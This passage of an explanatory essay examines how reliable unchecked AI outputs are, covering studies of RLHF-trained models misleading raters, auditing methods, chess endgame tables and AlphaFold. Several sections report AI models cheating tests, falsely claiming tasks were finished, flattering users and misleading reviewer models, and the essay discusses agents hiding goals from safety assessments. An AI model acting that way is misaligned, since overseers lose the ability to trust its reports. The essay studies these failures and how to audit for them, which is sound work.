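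The judges put at least as much effort into the later outputs. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a judge thought of, and its wrong answers about stories came with invented evidence and more consistent arguments.

The experiment became the standard evidence that approval training teaches models to mislead people, but later work weakened it considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories short. In roughly 86 to 88% of cases, the model saw too little of the story to work out the answer. The scoring model saw none of the story, only the question, the two possible answers and the argument. Neither model could tell which answer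 was correct, so training could reward little except a plausible argument. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model, gave it and the scoring model the full story, and let the model reason before answering. In one of the story set-ups, training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two set-ups, so nobody knows whether people would still have found the remaining errors harder to spot. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately to make the evaluation realistic, although its paper had not mentioned this.

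Cutting off the story is a poor way to train a model to answer questions about it, but raters in other work often can't see enough to judge. The original result may therefore describe hard-to-check outputs better than the easy task it used. However, when Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the missing-information problem with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as approval rose, which weakens that reading. The critics accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products whose developers trained on users' reactions. But the original experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

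In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Flattery can win approval for answers that are wrong. Users noticed it in this case, but they may miss a subtle error in a long argument.

Adding a second check reduces false acceptances only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each check passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the system is right half the time. A second, fully independent check would raise the share of passes that are right from 83% to 96%. If the second check missed exactly the same errors, the share would slip to 82%, because it would reject some right answers and no more of the wrong ones. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a series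 of checks can guarantee a low rate of false acceptance. The guarantee requires a known limit on each check's chance of passing a false claim, whatever the model does. Someone checking a conference schedule against 50 requirements has such a limit, since one requirement picked at random will expose a faulty schedule at least one time in 50, but someone reading a persuasive argument for funding a research programme does not.

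### When the system reports its own success

An agent that works for hours usually finishes by reporting what it has done, and a busy user may rely on that report to judge whether the work succeeded. Developers test how honest these reports are by giving models impossible coding tasks. Any claim of success on such a task is false, so developers can identify false claims without a better reference standard.

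Bowkis and colleagues quote two results from documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published with their models in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. The first rate measures attempts to cheat and the second measures false reports, so they don't show which model is more honest. Both companies have since released newer models.

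Impossible tasks are rare in ordinary work, but tasks beyond a model's ability are not. Suppose a model falsely claims success on 29% of the tasks it fails. If it completes 900 of 1,000 tasks, it makes 29 false claims, and 3% of its reported successes are false. If it completes 500, it makes 145 false claims, and the share rises to 22%. The rate of false claims may be lower when the failed task was possible, but it may also be higher, because an honest mistake is easier to make when a solution exists.

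In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes that the models he uses often oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. He bases this mainly on his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often gives very difficult or hard-to-check work and lets run for a long time without supervision. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see much less of this.

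In one of Greenblatt's examples, the model gave a false report and the tests wrongly accepted its work. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program switch between tasks while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the model described its work as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

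He found the same pattern elsewhere. Models that had not mentioned a serious flaw often pointed it out readily when he asked about problems, and he has not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. A user who asks the right question can therefore correct some false reports with little effort. But the first model's write-up sometimes misled a second model assigned to review the work, even when he had told the reviewer which kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so the reviewer's rating could be a poor measure of real progress. On some kinds of task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

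This is one person's experience, and he acknowledges that some of the behaviour might be plain incompetence. Other users told him that OpenAI's Codex had fewer of these problems. But his account is consistent with the test results for impossible tasks, and it concerns the kind of work that benchmarks leave out.

There is little evidence that newer models report their failures better. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly unfinished less often than Opus 4.5 did, but he thinks this is mostly because it can handle much more text. He also saw Opus 4.6 cheat more, though he had begun giving it tasks that invite cheating at about the time it came out. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, as its best-aligned so far. Greenblatt had not used it and guessed from the published documents that it was somewhat better behaved. He notes that it still cheated on about 20% of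 impossible tasks when clearly told not to, a rate similar to earlier models. Because of that instruction, the figure can't be compared with the 45% for Opus 4.7.

Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that these problems will be greatly reduced within a year on work like his. He thinks the failures that are easy to notice and measure will diminish fairly quickly, since they presumably also hamper research on more capable models and many commercial uses. He expects similar behaviour to persist on tasks where experts disagree, no program can verify the result, and checking an answer is almost as hard as producing one.

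## Are outputs that nobody checks as accurate as those that are checked?

If Greenblatt is right, unchecked outputs contain more errors than the record suggests. But some outputs are hard to check without being hard to produce, such as very long derivations made up of routine steps. Others are harder to produce than to check. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, may take an hour to solve and a minute to check.

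Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs. It gets 95% of the 500 easy ones right and 60% of the 500 hard ones, so 77.5% are right overall. People can check only half of the outputs, and the accuracy they measure depends on which half they check.

| Outputs that people cannot check | Accuracy of the checked half | Accuracy of the unchecked half | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard ones in equal numbers | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0 |
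| All 500 hard ones | 95% | 60% | 17.5 points |
| All 500 easy ones | 60% | 95% | −17.5 points |
| Easy and hard ones in equal numbers, but training left the system 15 points worse on unchecked work | 77.5% | 62.5% | 7.5 points |

The track record is badly inflated if the outputs that are hard for people to check are also hard for the system to produce. Even when the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated, the record is inflated if training improved only the kinds of output that somebody scores.

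### Is what is hard to check also hard to get right?

Long outputs tend to be both harder to get right and harder to check. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) calculates that a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step task without a mistake only 36.6% of the time, if mistakes are independent. At 95% per step, the figure is 0.6%. A longer task also has more steps to check. But Liang treats novelty and verifiability as separate dimensions. A new algorithm that comes with a test suite is hard to invent but easy to check, while a standard report is easy to write but somebody still has to read it. Liang's model is simplified, and the paper doesn't measure how often outputs are both hard to produce and hard to check.

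Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, ran 37 language models on nine sets of problems with known answers, from Sudoku to graduate-level science, and had models judge the solutions. They found that models judged solutions more accurately on the tasks that models solved more often.

Part of that relationship is automatic, because a judge that accepts everything is right whenever the solution is. Lu and colleagues also used a measure that avoids this, called verifier gain. It is the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right, so a judge that accepts everything scores zero. When models judged their own solutions, the gain was small and unrelated to how often models solved the task, but when they judged other models' solutions, the relationship remained, with larger gains on tasks that models solved more often.

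How easily an output can be checked also depends on the kind of task. Sudoku, two sets of school mathematics problems and a type of logic puzzle were easier to check than their difficulty would suggest. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but anybody can check a finished grid with a few comparisons. Questions that depend on specialised knowledge can't be checked so easily. A doctor who has never heard of a rare drug interaction can neither list it nor notice that an AI system left it out.

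Lu and colleagues compared final answers, while Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, studied mathematical arguments step by step. They gave 80 recent Olympiad problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 200 of the solutions. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours grading 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, and judged 58% of them correct. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no wrong steps.

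The researchers then had 29 models grade the same steps. GPT-5 was the best grader, and its scores imply that it accepted about 94% of the right steps and caught about 79% of the wrong ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B accepted 98% of the right steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones. Weak graders passed nearly everything, and models that were better at solving hard mathematics were generally better graders. A checker may therefore need some minimum ability to solve the problems it checks.

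Pandit and colleagues also found that when the three models graded their own solutions, they almost always judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. The researchers conclude that a checker may not have to be as capable as the system it checks. However, lenient grading alone could produce much of this result. A grader that passes every step judges correctly exactly the share of steps that were right, so it matches the solver's score without catching a single mistake. The finding is more meaningful for GPT-5, which caught most wrong steps.

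All three models caught mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of them, more easily than mistakes by the other two. If that pattern continues, better systems will make fewer mistakes, but people and models will miss a larger share of them.

Missing information can also make an output hard to check and hard to get right. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt removes. Suppose four answers are equally likely before anybody reads the prompt, and the prompt rules out two. It has removed one of the two bits of uncertainty, so the ceiling is 0.5, and training cannot raise it. More information can raise it if the missing facts exist somewhere, as in a medical diagnosis that needs another test. Majumdar argues that some of the remaining uncertainty is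 permanent when the right output depends on taste.

To illustrate this, Majumdar looked at benchmarks on which the five best models had similar scores, which he takes as a sign that progress has stalled. The best scores on such benchmarks were nearly perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. That fits the theory, but similar scores could also come from similar training or unreliable graders. The laboratory's choice between two research programmes also does not fit neatly into his categories. It does not depend on taste, but nobody has the deciding fact, which is how the rejected programme would have turned out.

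### The case that skill carries over

Training a model on tasks that people can score may also improve its outputs on tasks that nobody can score. Bowkis and colleagues attribute a view of this kind to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. On this view, if developers keep widening the range of tasks used in reinforcement learning, most of them verifiable, their models will also become good at tasks without clear answers. This is plausible, since a model that learns to look for counterexamples while proving theorems might also look for them when it compares research programmes.

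Researchers have tested simpler versions of the idea since 2023, when Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published their work on weak-to-strong generalisation. To imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves, they trained a strong model on a weak model's labels, mistakes included. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 90% after training on correct labels. If the strong model gets 80% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 20 of the 30 points, or two thirds of the gap.

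In OpenAI's experiments, the strong models consistently did better than their weak supervisors. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 often came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when the training let it favor its own confident answers over the supervisor's labels. But GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of human writing about such tasks. There may be little such writing about tasks beyond human ability.

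Other researchers kept the labels correct but supplied them only for easy problems. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Hase and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy data often did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data. Sun and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained to solve easy problems does not necessarily solve harder ones, but that a model trained to score solutions to easy problems can also score solutions to harder ones. If that held for tasks nobody can check, developers could train a grader on checkable work and use it on the rest.

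There is also evidence that a model can be accurate where people judge badly. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested models on guessing a blogger's gender from a text, which they do far better than people. The collection of blogs included the writers' genders, so the researchers could score the guesses without human judgement. The paper's method, which uses no human labels and searches for a set of answers that fit together according to the model, brought out more of the models' ability than either examples labelled by people or commercial training.

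The same paper reports a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, a rule the researchers did not tell the model. The method did no better than guessing, because it can only bring out a standard that the model already has. If a model did not learn from its training text how to compare two research programmes correctly, asking it for consistent answers will not teach it how.

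Models might at least be able to tell which of their unchecked answers to trust. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a classifier, using only science questions, to predict which questions a strong model could answer. Its predictions carried over to some degree to reading comprehension, common-sense questions and mathematics, but the answers were known in all of these subjects.

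### How far the gains reach

Accuracy usually falls as problems get harder. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) reports that on three sets of deductive puzzles, models without special training did significantly worse beyond the first few levels of difficulty. The debate about carry-over is therefore over how much training at one level helps at another.

Kordi and colleagues tested this with a finer scale than earlier researchers had used. They collected the results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and estimated every question's difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

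probability of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model two units above it has an 88% chance. The researchers sorted the questions in each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

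Training helped most on questions about as difficult as the training questions, and helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. On a broad test of academic knowledge, models trained on the easiest group of questions did well on the neighbouring groups, but their accuracy fell quickly from the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. When the gap was large, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. Almost none of the benefit carried over to other difficulty levels on a set of science questions, while a moderate amount did on school mathematics for one family of models.

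These results weaken the 2024 claims, but they don't refute Amodei's view. The training sets were small, with about 120 questions in each group for the science benchmark and about 1,200 for the largest. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and learned by imitating correct answers. Amodei's argument is about much larger models and reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, which Kordi and colleagues did not test.

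They also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or answer length, were poor guides to what was difficult for models. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on one mathematics benchmark. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 in another. The company that reweighted its record had its engineers sort answers into easy, medium and hard. If those classes don't match what is hard for the system, the "easy" class may contain many answers that the system tends to get wrong, and the "hard" class may contain answers it usually gets right. Which of these answers the engineers happen to check can then distort the estimate.

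Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods meant to get true answers from a model where people can't supply correct labels. Some of the methods learn from an easy task with labels, and others use no labels. Most of the methods use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The researchers argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most obvious difference between the examples, half the examples were true, and every question had an answer. They built data without these features.

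In one test, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the methods had to classify political statements as factually correct or incorrect, and nearly all of them sorted the statements by political leaning instead. People who could not tell which statements were true would have no reason to suspect that the labels were based on something else.

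The method that learned from easy labels had one notable success. A probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger could separate malicious computer commands from safe ones, although it had never seen a labelled command. Its area under the curve was 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters and 0.67 with a model of 8 billion. The probe did transfer between very different tasks, but how well depended on the model, and nobody could have known which result to expect without labelled commands to test the probe.

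The methods were also too confident when no answer existed. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements. A good method should score the value judgements near the middle of the scale, but all the methods scored them with about as much confidence as the mathematics. The researchers did not test every approach, and they admit that this mixture is unrealistic. They warn that a method could fail in real use without anyone noticing, because it would be most useful where nobody has the answers.

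### When nobody can score the task that matters

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute apply this problem to AI research itself. They consider a plan in which people hand AI agents a growing share of the work of making the next generation of AI safe. Each agent helps gather evidence that its successor is safe, and each round ends in a safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

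They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to define one. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their examples from safety research include judging what an experiment on a weaker model implies about a stronger one, and deciding how much a large body of evidence proves.

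Models already perform well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. In their reply to Amodei, Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can judge writing reliably, so developers can train models on human ratings of it. Good writing is therefore weak evidence that skill spreads from verifiable work to tasks where human ratings are unreliable.

Developers could instead train an agent on a proxy, an easier task that resembles the one they care about. For example, if they want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest, they could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent might learn a lot about what drives a model's behaviour. But it would learn only how models behave in those tests, so if the tests miss some form of dishonesty, an agent that predicts their results perfectly may miss it too.

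Testing whether skill on the proxy carries over to the true task requires scoring the agent on the true task, which researchers cannot do reliably. Kordi and colleagues could measure how far the effects of training extended because they had the answers at all ten levels of difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues suggest either developing a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the transfer without measuring it, or finding a better way to evaluate the true task, perhaps by splitting it into parts that people can judge. They note that some parts may be as contentious as the whole.

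Combining the parts is also difficult, because a conclusion can be wrong even if every piece of evidence is sound. Suppose ten independent studies each test whether a new agent has a hidden goal. An agent without one always passes, and an agent with one passes each test half the time. Before the tests, both possibilities seem equally likely. If the agent passes all ten, the probability of a hidden goal drops to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten studies share a mistaken assumption that lets any agent pass. After the same ten passes, the probability of a hidden goal is about 9%. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared assumptions to be more common in AI-written research, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes.

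They also expect the mistakes to look unfamiliar. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. In many sciences, later work exposes errors of judgement. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon it. In safety research, such a correction may come too late if a dangerous system is already in use.

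The paper contains no measurements of transfer, so it doesn't establish that accuracy drops on hard-to-supervise tasks. A developer could accept its whole argument and still believe that the drop is small. The closest evidence is the models' poor results on METR's open-ended tasks, which suggest a drop, although experts could still assess those tasks.

### Chess positions with a known best move

Chess engines play far better than any person, so people cannot check most of their moves by judgement. Engines earn their reputation by winning games, and this record can miss a mistake that no opponent is strong enough to punish. But moves in positions with seven or fewer pieces can be checked exactly. Computers have worked backwards from every possible ending and stored the results in endgame tables, which show whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw with best play.

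*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used such tables to score human players. Amateurs made many errors in these positions, and even the world's best players made a noticeable number. The paper contrasts the tables with ordinary engines, which choose strong moves but in most positions cannot guarantee that those moves are correct.

In 2021 Haque, Wei and Müller tested an engine in the same way, comparing the moves of Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself, with the tables for small endgames. Its neural network alone sometimes chose moves that gave away a win or a draw, and letting the engine search ahead removed most of these mistakes. So a system with a superhuman record can still be wrong in positions whose correct result is in a lookup table.

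Outside the tables, researchers can still catch some errors. *Chess AI* (2021) gave Leela a famous puzzle with a forced checkmate. The engine examined 60 million positions without finding it, because the winning line includes a sacrifice whose benefit appears only at the end. It spent 92.5% of its search on a different first move. Stockfish, which searches far more positions, found the checkmate after about 500 million. One puzzle can't give an error rate, and composers design puzzles to be deceptive, but this result shows that an engine can miss a win that another method proves exists.

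*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looked for contradictions instead. The rules of chess imply that certain pairs of positions, such as mirror images in some endings, must have the same value. The chess engine Leela sometimes gave them different values, so at least one had to be wrong. This method can find errors without knowing the right value, but it misses every case where the engine gives both positions the same wrong value.

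The endgame tables cover a tiny and unusual part of chess. With seven pieces or fewer, an engine's search can more often reach the end of the game, so the engine is probably more accurate there than in crowded positions. An error rate measured with the tables may be too low for the rest of the game. Search also helps Leela correct its network, because the rules of chess determine the winner once a line ends in checkmate, whereas a model that recommends a research programme has no comparable rules to use in a search.

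### Protein structures that no experiment has determined

DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. CASP, a regular contest, tests such programs on proteins whose shapes experimenters have determined but not yet published, so the programs cannot copy the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold's predictions were often about as accurate as the experiments.

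AlphaFold's public database contains more than 200 million predictions, while experimenters have published only a few hundred thousand structures, many of them of the same proteins. Fewer than one prediction in 500 can be checked against an experiment. If we assume nothing about the others, the accuracy of the whole database could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 100%.

Biologists still trust many of AlphaFold's unchecked predictions, and they have better reasons than the contest results alone. The same physics shapes every protein, and related proteins tend to have similar shapes. Experimenters also keep publishing new structures, which biologists can compare with AlphaFold's earlier predictions, so many predictions that are unchecked now will be checked later.

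Still, proteins with known shapes are not a random sample. X-ray crystallography, the traditional method, requires a protein to form crystals, and flexible proteins often don't. Experimenters also prefer proteins of medical interest, many of which belong to well-studied families. AlphaFold works by comparing a protein with its relatives, and DeepMind reported in 2021 that its accuracy dropped substantially when few related sequences were known. The least studied families may therefore be both the least checked and the hardest to predict, as in the second row of the table at the start.

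AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a structure. High scores generally go with accurate predictions, but researchers can confirm this only for proteins whose shapes they know. Some proteins have stretches with no single stable shape, so no experiment can provide one to compare with the prediction. AlphaFold still predicts a shape for these stretches, but it usually gives them low scores. Biologists know that many of these low scores are justified, because other laboratory methods can show that a stretch has no single stable shape.

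## How can unchecked outputs be brought into the record?

Biologists could test many of AlphaFold's low scores because they had a second laboratory method. The company in the invented example has 400 unchecked answers and no second method, so the obvious first step is to check a random sample of them.

### Random audits

In a random audit, every output has a known chance of selection, and the auditors check every output selected. Kawano and colleagues base their method on this condition, which reviews prompted by complaints or flags don't meet. A system already in use has outputs to sample, so the audit takes only the reviewers' time. Pinterest, for example, uses a daily random sample to estimate how much of its content breaks its rules.

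Suppose the company audits 300 of its 1,000 answers, chosen at random after the system has written them all so that the system can't treat the audited answers differently. On average, the sample contains 180 easy, 90 medium and 30 hard answers. The table shows what the audit would find in the two situations that the company could not distinguish using its own records.

| | Unchecked medium answers as good as checked ones | Unchecked medium answers much worse |
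|---|---|---|
| Right among 180 easy answers | 176 | 176 |
| Right among 90 medium answers | 81 | 63 |
| Right among 30 hard answers | no verdict | no verdict |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% to 95.7% | 79.7% to 89.7% |

The audit distinguishes the two situations with half as many answers as the engineers had already checked. The engineers still cannot tell whether the hard answers are right, but the audit measures how many there are, even if the company never recorded difficulty, because the engineers fail to reach a verdict on about a tenth of the answers drawn. They have to report those failures, because if they replaced each hard answer with one they could judge, they would report an accuracy of about 95% in the first situation, and the hard answers would again be missing from the record.

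An audit that finds no errors limits how high the error rate can plausibly be, though it doesn't show that the rate is zero. If a share p of all outputs is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 random checks with no errors, the upper limit is 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, traces the rule's first appearance in the medical literature to 1975. Drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never occurred in their trials.

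The limit applies only to the set of answers the auditors sampled from. If the company took its 300 answers from the easy and medium ones, it can claim an error rate under 1% for those but can't claim anything about the hard ones. The limit is also higher for any subgroup. If 60 of the 300 answers were about medicine, the error rate on medical questions could be as high as 5%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that a count of zero also depends on how thoroughly people looked. Suppose the engineers approve half of the wrong answers they see, as in the earlier example. Then 300 approvals put an upper limit of 1% on the rate of errors they would notice, and 2% on the rate of all errors.

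Rare errors take the most checks to rule out. An audit of 300 outputs has about a 74% chance of missing an error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, and showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 checks that find no errors.

### Sampling the documents that lawyers discard

Lawyers have audited random samples of the documents their searches left out for years. In American civil cases each side must hand over relevant documents, and a company may hold hundreds of thousands of emails. Its lawyers search them with keywords or AI and read only the results. In an elusion test, they then check a random sample of the remaining documents and count the relevant ones the search missed.

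In 2023, two companies in a patent dispute, Deal Genius and O2COOL, argued over such a test. The court had appointed a lawyer, Philip Favro, to settle their disagreements over emails. Favro explains in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* that Deal Genius read 2,397 random documents from its discarded pile and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. Two months later, it agreed to run one more search term that O2COOL had proposed. The search returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample.

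Favro calculated that the sample's rate of 0.08% meant about 530 missed documents across the full pile of 662,502. He thought that the 28 newly found documents cast doubt on the test, and he ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search. But even a perfectly drawn sample of that size would contain none of 28 particular documents about nine times in ten. Finding 28 is also quite consistent with an estimate of 530, which is very rough because the sample contained only two relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 70 to about 2,000. The search found more of the missed documents than the sample did, but only the sample gave an estimate of how many there were.

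Favro's other objection is stronger. Deal Genius had exported two people's entire mailboxes, so the pile probably contained hundreds of thousands of irrelevant emails. These lower the elusion rate without changing the number of missed documents. An AI developer could improve its audit results in the same way by adding trivial questions to the population.

A poor search can also have a low elusion rate, which is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives the example of a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. Lawyers keep 100,000 documents, 55,000 of them relevant, and discard the other 900,000. The elusion rate is only 5%, but the discarded documents include 45,000 relevant ones, so the search found only 55% of the relevant documents.

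The test costs far less than reading everything. In one case the article cites, handling 322,524 documents cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each. At that price, Deal Genius's sample would have cost about $5,900 and the whole pile $1.6 million. The test works because a lawyer can usually recognise a relevant document when she reads it. An elusion test can therefore cover outputs that people skipped to save time, but not those that nobody would know how to judge.

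### Medical notes that the judge did not flag

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, propose similar sampling for AI-written notes on patients' appointments. One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million appointments a week. Clinicians can't read them all, so developers use a second model, a judge, to score them and send doubtful ones to a person. In one of the paper's examples, a note omits the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the judge passes it if the scoring guide doesn't cover follow-up instructions.

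Reading only the notes that the judge flags would never reveal the failures it misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians to read a random sample of the unflagged notes as well. Where disagreements between clinician and judge get a second review, they also want a random sample of the agreements reviewed, because both may have made the same mistake. The reviewers shouldn't know the judge's verdict, because it could sway them. In a study of mammograms, wrong suggestions from an AI system roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

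The size of the sample matters much more than the total number of notes. A sample of 300 notes with no faults supports the same 1% upper limit on the error rate whether it comes from ten thousand notes or a million. But at a million notes a week, a 1% error rate would still mean 10,000 faulty ones. Hospitals would also need to repeat the sampling whenever the developer updates the system or the judge.

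The paper proposes this scheme but doesn't report a trial of it. It also mentions evidence that clinicians may be an unreliable reference standard. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but showed only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's flags mattered. A clinician can say with confidence whether a note includes the chest-pain instruction, but several may reasonably disagree about whether the note is complete enough. For questions of judgment like this, an audit can show how much experts' opinions vary.

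### Getting more from each check

An auditor who can check only 200 outputs must choose which ones. In a stratified audit, the auditor sorts the outputs into groups, checks a random sample from each, and estimates overall accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of all outputs. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* forms the groups from the model's own stated confidence. The model can be badly overconfident without biasing the estimate, because the auditor uses the stated confidence only for sorting.

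The paper tests this on 8,000 multiple-choice questions, of which GPT-5.5 answered 80.54% correctly. It simulates 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. The typical error of the estimate was 4.56 percentage points when each confidence group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 points when the number of checks was proportional to the group's size. By the standard formula, a plain random sample of 200 would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so equal numbers were worse than no grouping. The model was highly confident in most of its answers, so giving each group the same number of checks put most of the checks in the small groups where it was less confident.

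An AI judge can help estimate how many unchecked answers are right if people check a random sample to correct for its errors. Suppose a judge accepts 92% of 10,000 answers. Engineers check a random 200 and find 172 right, but the judge accepted 186 of those 200. The judge's acceptance rate in the sample is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 92 − 7, or 85%. This method is called prediction-powered inference. The estimate is right on average however poor the judge is, but it is more precise than an estimate from the 200 checks alone only if the judge's verdicts tend to match the engineers' findings. Kawano and colleagues point out that the correction fails if people chose the 200 answers for a reason related to their quality.

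Correcting a judge's pass rate for its two error rates, as Jain and colleagues did, may save little human labeling. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* tried 56 pairings of a model with a judge, and the judge reduced the number of human labels needed for a given precision in only 6 of them. On a second benchmark, which included images, it did so in none. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers, yet an evaluation that relied on it would have needed about four times as many human labels as a random audit, because it accepted too many wrong answers and measuring how many also takes human labels. The calculation still overstates the savings, because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure how often the judge accepts them.

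None of these methods gives evidence about a group without any checks, though some produce a number for it. Kawano and colleagues adjust the estimates for groups with few checks by pulling them towards an estimate based on the other groups, which made them more accurate on average. The strength of the pull depends on how uncertain the group's own estimate is and how much groups usually differ. Suppose a hard group's own checks give an estimate of 60% accuracy, give or take 10 points, while the other groups give 90% and groups usually differ by about 5 points. The group's own estimate gets a weight of 5² ÷ (5² + 10²), or 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 90, or 84%. A group with no checks would get the other groups' 90%.

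### Treating unchecked outputs as unlabelled

Some records, such as OpenAI's formalised proofs, contain only successes. Counting the unchecked outputs as failures would make the system look far worse than it is. Positive-unlabelled learning, a family of methods from computer science, handles data in which some cases are confirmed positives and the rest are a mix of positives and negatives.

The simplest version requires knowing the chance that a right output gets confirmed. Suppose the company kept only its 580 confirmed successes and assumed that every right answer had a 60% chance of confirmation, since the engineers checked 60% of all answers. It would estimate 580 ÷ 0.6, or 967, right answers. That is an accuracy of 96.7%, the same as in the raw record, and it is inflated because the engineers were far more likely to check easy answers than hard ones.

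Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, use a more elaborate version to correct AI judges that compare two answers. People have marked the better answer in some pairs, while the rest have only the judge's verdict. The method represents each pair as a list of numbers that captures the difference between the preferred answer and the other one. It then matches some of the unlabelled pairs to the human-verified ones, and reverses the judge's verdict on pairs that resemble the verified ones too little. In the paper's experiments, this brought the verdicts closer to human preferences.

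The mathematical guarantee assumes that the verified preferences come from the same distribution as the correct ones among the unlabelled pairs. But according to the paper, people usually review fluent or high-impact outputs and leave weaker or ambiguous ones alone. If so, a correct verdict about an unusual pair may look unlike anything in the verified set, and the method would reverse it. The method needs no new training or checks, but it evaluates unchecked outputs by their resemblance to checked ones, and it is unclear whether correct outputs that had no chance of being checked would resemble them.

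### Tasks with hidden answers

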